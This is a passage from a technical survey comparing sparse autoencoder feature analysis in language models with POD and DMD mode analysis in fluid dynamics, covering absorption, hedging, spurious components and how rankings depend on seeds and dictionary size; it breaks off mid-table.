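The researchers found a clear case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it had by far the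 largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe direction from the feature, so the model was using the absorbed component.

To measure absorption more widely, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features for the letter fired. They counted a case of absorption if one other feature had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. Every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where a main feature still fires weakly or where several features share the absorption.

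The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a version that detects partial and shared absorption. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this version gives more consistent results across layers because it measures each feature's contribution to the probe instead of its ablation effect. But a feature's contribution to the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

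Feature splitting divides a concept more visibly. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the best k features for a letter, then added one more feature and counted a split if the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. The score for "L" jumped when they added a second feature, while the score for "N" barely changed. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

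Splitting a concept across several features doesn't necessarily make them harder to interpret, but it lowers the concept's scores when features are ranked individually. If ten features share a concept equally and never fire together, each has a tenth of the energy and a tenth of the average ablation effect. A less important concept with only one feature can then outrank all ten.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

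*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few features and only one of two correlated concepts has a feature, training mixes part of the other concept into it. This happens because the squared reconstruction error is lower when the feature reconstructs both concepts imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly.

In the simplest case, this is the POD calculation. Consider an SAE with one feature, no constant term, and the same direction for encoder and decoder. Without a sparsity penalty, its best direction for the parent and child above is the leading eigenvector of E[xxᵀ], which in the coordinates (f₀, f₁) is

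[0.25, 0.05; 0.05, 0.05].

The eigenvector contains 0.24 parts of the child for each part of the parent. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on concepts with these frequencies, the feature contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Their SAE had a separate encoder and a constant term, so the agreement didn't depend on the simplifications. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't remove the child from the feature, because the child never occurs without the parent and including it therefore doesn't make the feature fire more often.

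Hedging can distort a ranking by effect. Suppose the output depends only on the child concept, with slope 1. On a token with only the parent concept, the parent's mixed feature has an activation of 0.97, and ablating it removes 0.22 units of the child concept, even though that concept is absent. The mixed feature's mean absolute ablation effect over all tokens is 0.059, while a clean feature for the child would score 0.05. The mixed feature would therefore rank above the clean one, although the parent concept has no influence on the output.

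To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it, and trained the original further for just as long. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement within a random space of the same size. If the old features contained parts of the new concepts, they should lose those parts once the new features are added.

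On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It declined with width but remained above zero at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. A separate case study added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192. The new feature responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

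Mixing follows from the training objective in both fields, but for different reasons. POD mixes overlapping patterns because its modes must be orthogonal, and adding modes doesn't fix this. An SAE has no such constraint, but it hedges when it has too few features and absorbs when the sparsity penalty for activating another feature is too high. The same theorem applies to POD and hedging, but only in the one-feature case. Absorption at most resembles POD's mixing, because POD has no sparsity penalty.

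### Matryoshka SAEs

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. To reduce absorption, Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested levels must each reconstruct the activation alone. A small inner level has no room for a "short" feature, so its "starts with S" feature must also fire on that word, or the level's reconstruction error would rise.

However, Chanin and colleagues point out that each inner level of a Matryoshka SAE is itself a narrow SAE, so the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. POD modes are optimal at every cutoff r, and the Matryoshka loss optimizes for something similar at a few dictionary sizes. The dictionary is therefore under the same pressure that makes a leading POD mode a compromise between processes.

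Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts some. The researchers therefore tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the inner levels less weight. In a small example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect features.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features and five levels on Gemma 2 2B, using ten random seeds per setting. The best compromise gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. SAEs with this weighting did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs in tests of splitting, classification with a few features, and targeted edits, and absorption stayed low. Larger weights on the inner levels worked better in a related test of removing a spurious concept, but the researchers could not explain why. They also show that one weight can't always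 balance every parent and child, so some mixing remains.

Another option is to rank the model's own neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Ranking them avoids mixing caused by the SAE's objective, but there is no guarantee that each concept has one neuron.

### Signs of mixing

A practitioner can look for mixing before relying on a ranking.

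| Sign | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A POD coefficient has strong peaks at unrelated frequencies | One mode blends several processes | Whether the pattern separates when one splits the data into frequency bands |
| Two POD modes have similar patterns and the same frequencies | Several modes share one process | Whether they are a traveling pair, which is harmless if kept together |
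| A scatter plot of two POD coefficients has arms at an angle to the axes | Overlapping patterns that seldom occur together | Whether a sparse dictionary places a component along each arm |
| A feature misses some examples that a linear probe catches | Absorption | Which features fire on those examples, and whether their decoder directions overlap with the probe |
| Old decoder directions move toward newly added features during further training | Hedging | Whether the old and new features respond to related text |
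| A classifier improves sharply when it gets a second feature | Splitting | Whether the features respond to variants of one concept |

The probe and classifier tests work only for concepts that someone has thought of and can label. Comparing a feature's encoder and decoder directions may reveal absorption without labels, because absorption changes the two directions differently, while hedging changes them in the same way. But Chanin and colleagues caution that the directions can differ for other reasons.

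When these checks find mixing, scoring the affected components as a group is safer. In the 45-degree example, the two POD modes together span the same plane as the two processes, so the pair's total energy and total effect are correct even though each mode's own score is wrong. For a split or absorbed concept, the group should include the specific features that fire where the general one does not. Ablating a whole feature such as "short" also removes the rest of its meaning, so measuring the effect of the shared concept alone requires removing only the component along the probe direction.

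## Checking for spurious modes and spurious features

A spurious component has no counterpart in the system, unlike a mixed component, which describes real processes but combines them badly. Spurious components come from noise, too little data or the method itself, and they can still rank highly.

### Where spurious DMD modes come from

DMD returns r modes if the user keeps r singular values, regardless of how many the flow has. Measurement noise is the most familiar source of extra modes. The least-squares fit includes every fluctuation in the data, so some modes describe noise. Weiner and Semaan also count turbulent fluctuations with little coherence as noise, so even data from an accurate simulation can produce such modes.

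Too high a rank makes this worse. With as many modes as snapshots, a linear map can reproduce every recorded transition exactly, even if the snapshots are random numbers. Weiner and Semaan describe Gavish and Donoho's rule for choosing the rank. For a square data matrix, the rule keeps only the singular values above about 2.86 times the median.

Spurious modes can also come from delay coordinates, which stack several successive snapshots into one long vector. Stacking helps when there are few measurements. With a single sensor, ordinary DMD can only fit xₖ₊₁ = axₖ, which cannot describe a sine wave, but stacking two successive readings lets DMD describe one. However, stacking s + 1 snapshots makes the vector s + 1 times as long. DMD then often returns more modes than the system has, as Bronstein, Wiegner and colleagues (2022) point out in *The spatiotemporal coupling in delay-coordinates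 dynamic mode decomposition*.

Finally, the dynamics may not preserve the chosen list of observables. Take the earlier example x₁ → 0.9x₁, x₂ → 0.5x₂ + x₁², and leave x₁² off the list. If the states cover the square from −1 to 1 evenly, the model DMD fits has x₂ halving at every step. This omits the x₁² term, and more data will not correct the error. Longer lists don't always help either. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) defines spectral pollution as false eigenvalues that accumulate as the approximation gets larger.

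A mode with a large amplitude can still be spurious, because the amplitude describes the recorded data, which include noise. Nearly parallel modes, as in the earlier example, can also have huge amplitudes that cancel each other.

### Testing a mode on held-out snapshots

A DMD mode implies a prediction. If φ(x) is the mode's coefficient in state x, then φ should change by a factor of μ at every step. Zhang and colleagues turned this into an accuracy criterion:

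1. Split the pairs of successive snapshots into training data and test data.
2. Run DMD on the training data. For each eigenvalue μ, keep the vector w that reads off the coefficient, φ(x) = w*x. (The star means transpose and complex conjugate.)
3. On the test data, compute

α = Σₖ |φ(xₖ₊₁) − μφ(xₖ)| / Σₖ |φ(xₖ)|.

A perfect mode has α = 0 on noise-free data. If α is near 1, the error is about as large as the coefficient, and the mode is unreliable.

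Suppose DMD returns mode P with μ = 0.9 and mode Q with μ = 0.8, and that four successive test snapshots give these coefficients:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 1.00, 0.91, 0.81, 0.74 | 10, 3, 6, −2 |
| Predictions for the last three | 0.900, 0.819, 0.729 | 8, 2.4, 4.8 |
| Absolute errors | 0.010, 0.009, 0.011 | 5, 3.6, 6.8 |
| α | 0.011 | 0.81 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, we accept P and reject Q, although Q starts with ten times the amplitude.

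Zhang and colleagues checked the criterion on a two-variable nonlinear system with known eigenvalues, using 100 training pairs, 100 test pairs and 36 polynomial observables. For the sixth eigenvalue, α was about 10⁻¹⁵ and the computed function matched the true one almost perfectly. The function for the 13th eigenvalue requires x₁⁶, which was not among the observables. Its α was about 10⁻³, and its error was about as large as the function itself. The criterion ranked the two correctly, but an α of 10⁻³ would look excellent by itself, so comparing values within one analysis is safer than relying on a universal threshold.

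They also tested how noise interacts with the number of observables. After they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the training data, a method with 21 observables still found the eigenvalues 1 and 0.9. Methods with infinitely many observables overfitted the noise and found only the eigenvalue 1, which belongs to a constant function.

On two laboratory flows, the criterion selected the frequencies that earlier work had identified, including the shedding frequency of a cylinder wake at a Reynolds number of 413. Ranking by amplitude gave the same result for both flows. These experiments confirm that the criterion works on noisy data, but they don't show that it works better than ranking by amplitude.

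### Residual DMD

Colbrook and Townsend introduced residual DMD in 2021, and Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022), in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, applied it to fluids. With equal weights for all snapshots, the residual is

res(μ, φ)² = Σₖ |φ(xₖ₊₁) − μφ(xₖ)|² / Σₖ |φ(xₖ)|².

This is nearly the accuracy criterion, but it uses squares instead of absolute values. In the example above, the residual is 0.011 for P and 0.76 for Q. For the misleading observable x₂, the error at each step is x₁², so the residual is √(0.2/0.333) = 0.77. After x₁² is added to the list, DMD can find the combination x₂ − 3.23x₁², which halves exactly at every step, so its residual is zero.

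The algorithm computes all the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, calculates the residual of each pair, and discards every pair whose residual is above a chosen ε. The matrices Ψ_X and Ψ_Y contain the observables evaluated at the snapshots and at their successors. The only product the algorithm needs beyond those used in ordinary DMD is Ψ_Y*Ψ_Y, which can be computed from the same data.

Residual DMD also has a guarantee. As the number of snapshots grows and the list of observables stays fixed, every accepted eigenvalue satisfies

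‖(K − μ)⁻¹‖⁻¹ ≤ ε,

where K is the Koopman operator. In words, a change to K of about size ε would be enough to make μ part of its spectrum. If K is normal, μ must lie within ε of the true spectrum. If K is non-normal, the distance can be much larger. For example, the matrix [0.5, 100; 0, 0.5] has only the eigenvalue 0.5, but replacing its zero with 0.0001 gives 0.4 and 0.6.

A small residual also limits forecast error. According to *Beyond expectations* (2023), if the residual is at most ε, the error after n steps is at most proportional to nε. If the system doesn't amplify φ, a residual of 0.01 limits the error after ten steps to about 10%.

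Here too, the residuals have to be computed on fresh data. Colbrook and colleagues prove that when there are as many independent observables as snapshots, every residual on the training data is exactly zero, so every spurious mode passes the check. They therefore choose the observables with one set of snapshots and compute the residuals with another.

They tried this on the wake of a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100, where the true eigenvalues all lie on the unit circle. They used 500 snapshots to build the observables and 1,000 later ones to compute the residuals. With 200 linear observables, some modes had residuals of about 10⁻⁸, but many spurious eigenvalues also appeared inside the circle. The linear observables captured the harmonics of the shedding frequency accurately up to about the 35th, and a set of 400 nonlinear functions did better on the higher ones. As a check, they looked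 for the smallest residual that any function could achieve with μ = −0.5, which lies 0.5 from the circle. As they added functions, this minimum fell toward 0.5, the limit the theory requires, so a tolerance of 0.1 would never accept this false eigenvalue.

A mode can pass the test without being important. For example, a constant function with μ = 1 has a residual of zero in every system but contains no information about the flow. The test can't find modes that DMD missed, and it accepts aliases, which are false frequencies that appear when snapshots are too far apart in time. A 9 Hz oscillation sampled ten times per second looks exactly like a 1 Hz oscillation. Held-out snapshots taken at the same rate will confirm the wrong frequency, so detecting the error requires faster sampling.

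### A consistency check for delay coordinates

With stacked snapshots, a mode is itself a stack of patterns. If a true mode has pattern p and eigenvalue μ, successive blocks of the long vector should be

p, μp, μ²p, …, μˢp.

A mode with eigenvalue 0.9 is consistent if each block is 0.9 times the one before it, as in 1, 0.9 and 0.81 but not 1, 0.4 and 0.7. Bronstein and colleagues use this relation to separate true modes from spurious ones. In their tests on several simulated systems, the method selected modes better than ranking by amplitude did when the noise was strong.

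However, the blocks alone can be misleading. Successive stacked vectors share most of their entries, and a full-rank fit to enough data copies the shared entries from one vector to the next. All its modes then have consistent blocks, including those that describe noise. The check is informative only if the truncated fit no longer copies these entries exactly, and the held-out test is still necessary.

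### SAEs trained on random networks

A spurious SAE feature would be one that corresponds to nothing the language model represents or uses. Nobody has a list of what the model represents, so researchers usually judge a dictionary by indirect scores. One is automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature based on passages that activate it, then uses the description to recognize further activations.

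In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on anything the model has learned. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using versions with the trained weights, the weights before training, and two kinds of randomly redrawn weights. As another control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. They scored 100 features from each SAE.

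SAEs on random networks scored much like those on trained networks in many settings, while the noise control scored near chance. But in the random networks, most features responded to one or a few specific tokens, such as "papers" or "trainers", at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions.

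A random network can pass on the sparse structure of text, which partly explains why an SAE can find features in it. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a sparse combination with the same z. In that sense the features may be faithful to the random network, which does preserve information about tokens, but they aren't evidence of learned computation.

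Two earlier results seem to conflict with Heap and colleagues' finding. Anthropic's 2023 study found that automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and a 2024 study of chess models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. Heap and colleagues reply that they also saw lower scores for random versions of their small models, and that the gap narrowed as models grew. They argue that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare. They also claim only that high average scores do not establish that an SAE has found learned features; trained models may well have such features.

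### Random directions that score well

Another baseline keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) froze either the decoder directions or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. A third version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features.

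| Score | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are less random than they sound, because each leaves part of the SAE free to learn. The third can learn strongly meaningful directions. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The scores still fail where a residual test would not, because they barely change when the SAE's learning is severely restricted.

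Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data made by mixing 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three found only 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them very common directions. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an individual feature is real, especially a rare one.

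### From a matching direction to an inert feature

Researchers often count a concept as recovered if some decoder direction has a high cosine similarity with the concept's direction. This doesn't test the encoder, which determines when the feature fires. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) checked whether features matched this way also had a causal effect, using a toy network that represents 22 concepts in eight dimensions. Bal trained a good TopK SAE with four active features per input and a deliberately poor one with 13. A matched feature counted as causally inert if it never fired in 500 samples that contained the concept alone, since ablating it on those samples would have no effect.

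| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original run: inert, out of all 22 best matches | 2 | 17 |
| Repeat run: concepts recovered (cosine at least 0.90) | 22 | 18 |
| Repeat run: inert among those recovered | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

In the audit's headline result, up to 77% of recovered features (17 of 22) are inert. But only one of those 17 matches had a cosine above 0.90, and the other 16 had already failed the geometric test. The repeat run, in which Bal made the training deterministic, gives a better estimate of how often a successful match is inert.

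All five inert matches in the repeat run, with cosines as high as 0.9998, have the same cause. The toy network represents some pairs of concepts with opposite directions. If the cosine's sign is ignored, one feature can match both concepts, but its activation can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. Requiring a positive cosine would have rejected these matches without any intervention. Bal also kept only the best match for each concept, so another feature with a slightly lower cosine may have fired for the concept.

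A feature that is inert in this sense can still be useful for steering. Pushing the activations along the negative of its direction raised the output for the missing concept, and the effect on that concept was 143 to 310 times the average effect on the other concepts. However, the feature's activation could not be used to detect the concept.

Bal then audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5. One of the seven matched features was inert, but seven is too few to estimate how often that happens. One feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so a nearest match alone is weak evidence that a feature represents a concept.

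### Dense and dead features

Dead features have decoder directions that can match a concept by chance, but a count of activations removes them before the geometric comparison.

Dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are harder to judge because they seldom have an obvious meaning and look like by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether they are by-products, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the space spanned by the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder, which produced far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equally large set of ordinary features, the dense features reappeared. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features.

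Dense features therefore reflect something in the activations, though this experiment can't show that the model uses it. Ablation gives evidence that the model uses some of them. Sun and colleagues found a few that, when ablated, changed the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions much more than 50 randomly chosen features did. Other dense features track the position in a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token. Discarding every feature that fires often is a common first step, but it can remove real features.

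### What can replace the residual test

DMD predicts each mode's coefficient in the next snapshot, so we can check a mode by computing the residual between the predicted and actual coefficients. We can't do this for a standard SAE feature, because it comes with no prediction about the next token, the next layer or the output.

Null baselines fill part of the gap by showing what scores the method produces when the structure of interest is absent.

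| Baseline | What it removes | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random network weights | Everything the model learned | The score may reflect the text or the architecture |
| Random SAE directions | Part of what the SAE learned | The score does not depend on having the right directions |
| Random edits of equal size | The choice of feature | The effect comes from the size of the edit |
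| Shuffled data | A chosen kind of structure | The method can produce such components without it |

A shuffled control must destroy the structure that the method uses. Putting snapshots in random order destroys the dynamics, so DMD on the shuffled record shows what residuals to expect from modes with no dynamics behind them. A standard SAE treats every activation vector separately, so shuffling their order changes nothing. An SAE control needs to shuffle each entry independently across tokens, or use Gaussian vectors with the same covariance. In toy experiments with Gaussian controls, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct truly sparse data than Gaussian data, but the difference almost disappeared after both had passed through a random two-layer network. A Gaussian control at the input may therefore be too weak if the network itself makes activations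 look sparse.

The baselines only partly resemble the residual test, because most are used to evaluate a score or a whole dictionary rather than single features. One can test single features by requiring each to score above, say, 99% of the null features. But in a dictionary of 65,536 features, about 655 would pass even if all were spurious.

A closer equivalent would give each feature a prediction that can fail. Its written description already predicts which new passages will activate it, but descriptions of features from random networks pass that test too. The effect of an ablation on unseen prompts is a better choice. On training prompts, one could estimate the average change c in the output per unit of activation, predict a change of czₚ on each new prompt p with activation zₚ, and compare it with the measured change Δₚ:

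error = Σₚ |Δₚ − czₚ| / Σₚ |Δₚ|.

Suppose c = −0.2 for two features, and each has activations of 1, 2 and 4 on three new prompts. The predicted changes are −0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. If ablating one feature changes the output by −0.25, −0.35 and −0.85, the error is 0.10. If ablating the other changes it by −0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, the error is 1.36, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

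The prediction must be fixed before looking at the new prompts, as it was in Liu and Deng's ablation test, where the predictions came from the weights alone. Recomputing the gradient on each prompt would accurately estimate the effect of small edits along any direction, even a random one, so that accuracy would not be evidence about the feature. Even with a fixed prediction, edits of the same size along a random direction are a useful control, because a random direction may also have a steady effect on the output.

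A feature can fail such a test and still be real, because its effect may depend on context. Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense features whose meaning seemed to change from text to text. They steered the model toward one feature in a pair, and another language model judged which feature's passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that steered most reliably, it rated 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A prediction for these features would have to include the context, whereas a DMD mode's eigenvalue is supposed to hold in every state.

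## Checking dependence on the inner product, the seed and the dictionary size

A component that is neither mixed nor spurious may still rank first only because of an arbitrary choice, such as the units of one variable, the random seed of a training run or the size of a dictionary. One can test this by changing the choice and recomputing the ranking.

### How the definition of energy changes a POD ranking

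Before POD can rank modes by energy, someone has to choose an inner product, which defines how the squares of different variables add up. The general form is ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀQy, where Q is a symmetric, positive definite matrix of weights, and the modes then solve

RQφⱼ = λⱼφⱼ.

The plain version uses Q = I. Rowley (2008), in *Reduced-order models for flow control*, counts the choice of Q among the limitations of POD, because the method gives no guidance on it.

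Suppose a probe in a flow records velocity, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and pressure, with a standard deviation of 1 kilopascal. The variances are 4 and 1, so velocity ranks first with 80% of the energy. In hectopascals, which are ten times smaller, the variance of the pressure is 100, and pressure ranks first with 96%. If the two variables are correlated, the modes change too:

| | Pressure in kilopascals | Pressure in hectopascals |
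|---|---|---|
| First mode, no correlation | Velocity alone (80% of energy) | Pressure alone (96%) |
| First mode, correlation of 0.5 | 0.30 kPa for every 1 m/s (86%) | 0.97 kPa for every 1 m/s (97%) |

In the second row, re-sorting the old modes wouldn't help, because the two choices of units give physically different patterns.

Physics rules out many inner products for a fluid flow but can still leave a choice. In an incompressible flow, the variables are all velocities, and kinetic energy mostly determines the inner product. On an uneven grid, each point must also be weighted by the volume around it, or finely gridded regions get extra weight. A compressible flow also has thermodynamic variables, which is why Rowley, Colonius and Murray included them in the energy in 2004. One way to include them uses the local speed of sound c. In an ideal gas, the internal energy per unit mass is c²/(γ(γ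 − 1)) and the enthalpy is c²/(γ − 1), where γ is about 1.4 for air. Adding either to the kinetic energy gives a physically meaningful total, but for air, using enthalpy gives the thermodynamic part about 1.4 times as much weight.

The inner product also affects the Galerkin models built on the modes. Rowley notes that projection can even change whether a steady state is stable, and gives a condition that prevents this for a stable one. The energy V(x) = xᵀQx must never increase along trajectories near the steady state. If P is the orthogonal projection onto the retained modes in the same inner product, and x is a state of the reduced-order model, then

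dV/dt = 2⟨x, Pf(x)⟩ = 2⟨x, f(x)⟩ ≤ 0,

so the energy can't increase in the model either. Take the stable system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −2x₂,

and keep the single pattern (1, 1)/√2. With the ordinary inner product, the one-mode model is da/dt = 3.5a, which grows without limit. With Q = [0.50, 1.67; 1.67, 8.58], it is da/dt = −0.08a, which decays. The pattern is the same in both models.

This Q is the observability Gramian when both variables are outputs. Rowley describes balanced truncation as POD with this Gramian as the inner product, so the user no longer has to choose an inner product for the state.

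### Modes of nearly equal energy

Even with a fixed inner product, the data may not determine individual modes. If λ₁ = λ₂ = λ, then

R(cos θ φ₁ + sin θ φ₂) = λ(cos θ φ₁ + sin θ φ₂)

for every angle θ, so every direction in the plane of φ₁ and φ₂ is a POD mode. The data determine the plane but not which two perpendicular directions to use. The two modes of a traveling pair, like those in the channel flow, are the usual example in fluids.

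Nearly equal energies have much the same effect when the record is finite. By a widely used rule of thumb from North and colleagues (1982), the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ is about λ√(2/N) for N independent snapshots, and two modes will mix strongly if this error is as large as the gap between their eigenvalues. If the true energies are 1.05 and 1.00 and there are 200 independent snapshots, the sampling error is about 0.105, twice the gap. A chance correlation of typical size between the two coefficients then rotates the computed modes by about 35 degrees. If the energies were 2 and 1, the rotation would be about 6 degrees. Successive snapshots of a flow resemble each other, so N is usually much smaller than the number of snapshots recorded.

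Rotation also makes rankings by effect unreliable. If an output depends only on the first true mode, with slope 1, then after a 35-degree rotation the squared slopes of the two computed modes are about 0.67 and 0.33. A slightly different record could reverse their order. The squared slopes always sum to 1, so the plane's score is reproducible even though the scores of its individual modes are not. One can check for this by computing POD on each half of the record and comparing the planes as well as the individual modes.

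### SAEs trained from different seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. For comparison, a random direction's best match among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15.

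On one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained from different seeds, shared 42% of their features. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more active features, and rose with longer training.

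At least one of the features without a partner was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activations well, but its cosine similarity with the closest feature in the other run was only 0.10. A researcher who ranks a single dictionary may therefore miss some interpretable features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, scaled this up to 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a new run would contain a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if this probability was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. The type of SAE mattered a great deal:

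| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible SAE also reconstructed the activations least well. Longer training reduced the share of TopK features that were unstable, but that share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

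Unlike automated interpretability scores, stability distinguishes trained models from models with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

They also found that unstable features matter less on average. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four random unstable features for every random stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

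### Subspaces that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features from different runs at least span the same space, as rotated POD modes do. The leading directions of one run's unstable features described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own leading directions did.

A synthetic test shows how this can happen. The test used data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The plane itself reappeared more reliably than its directions. Because the plane contains so many directions, different small sets of features can reconstruct the same point, and the seed determines which set an SAE learns.

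This resembles the rotation of POD modes with equal eigenvalues, where every rotation is equally good. The mathematics is different, though, because an SAE has no eigenvalues and sparsity would normally select particular directions. The researchers also caution that the synthetic test shows only one possible cause of instability.

The recurring subspaces are also large. The unstable features of GPT-2 have an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%. Any claim that a subspace recurs should therefore include the overlap expected by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports this for a different group of features, those unusually well aligned with PC1. The overlap between runs was 0.68 on GPT-2, compared with 0.59 by chance, and 0.36 on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.04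 by chance. These subspaces overlap more than chance predicts, but they are far from identical.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Computing 20 POD modes instead of 10 leaves the first 10 unchanged, but doubling the size of an SAE may not preserve the original features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses a method called SAE stitching to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Some features of a larger dictionary capture something that the smaller one missed, while others resemble features that the smaller one already had.

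A larger dictionary does not necessarily come closer to a set of basic units either. The same paper trains a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, and finds that many of these directions break down further into interpretable parts. It recommends trying several sizes to see which suits the task. The "50 most important features" in a ranking therefore refers to different things in dictionaries of 4,096 and 65,536 features, and the two lists need separate checks.

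Dhor and Chen argue that tuning cannot remove the dependence on seed and size, because the SAE objective has no condition that makes the features unique. They propose using the eigenvalues of a Koopman fit instead. This avoids the problem but, as they acknowledge, doesn't give a list of features that a person could read.

### When the top of the ranking is the least reproducible part

Delisle and Tan found that the features ranked highest by ablation were not the reproducible ones, so the seed can affect the top of the ranking. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions of the activation vector at a few tokens, often the first. Early feed-forward layers produce them, and attention heads then direct much of their attention to those tokens. Because of these activations, the first principal component (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle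 layers of the models Delisle and Tan studied.

They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on ten models, using several seeds for each. They ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when each one was ablated from the SAE's reconstruction. They again counted a feature as shared only if the decoder cosine was at least 0.7. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 features shared | All features shared | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
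|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 47.8% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% | 46.6% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 66.2% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
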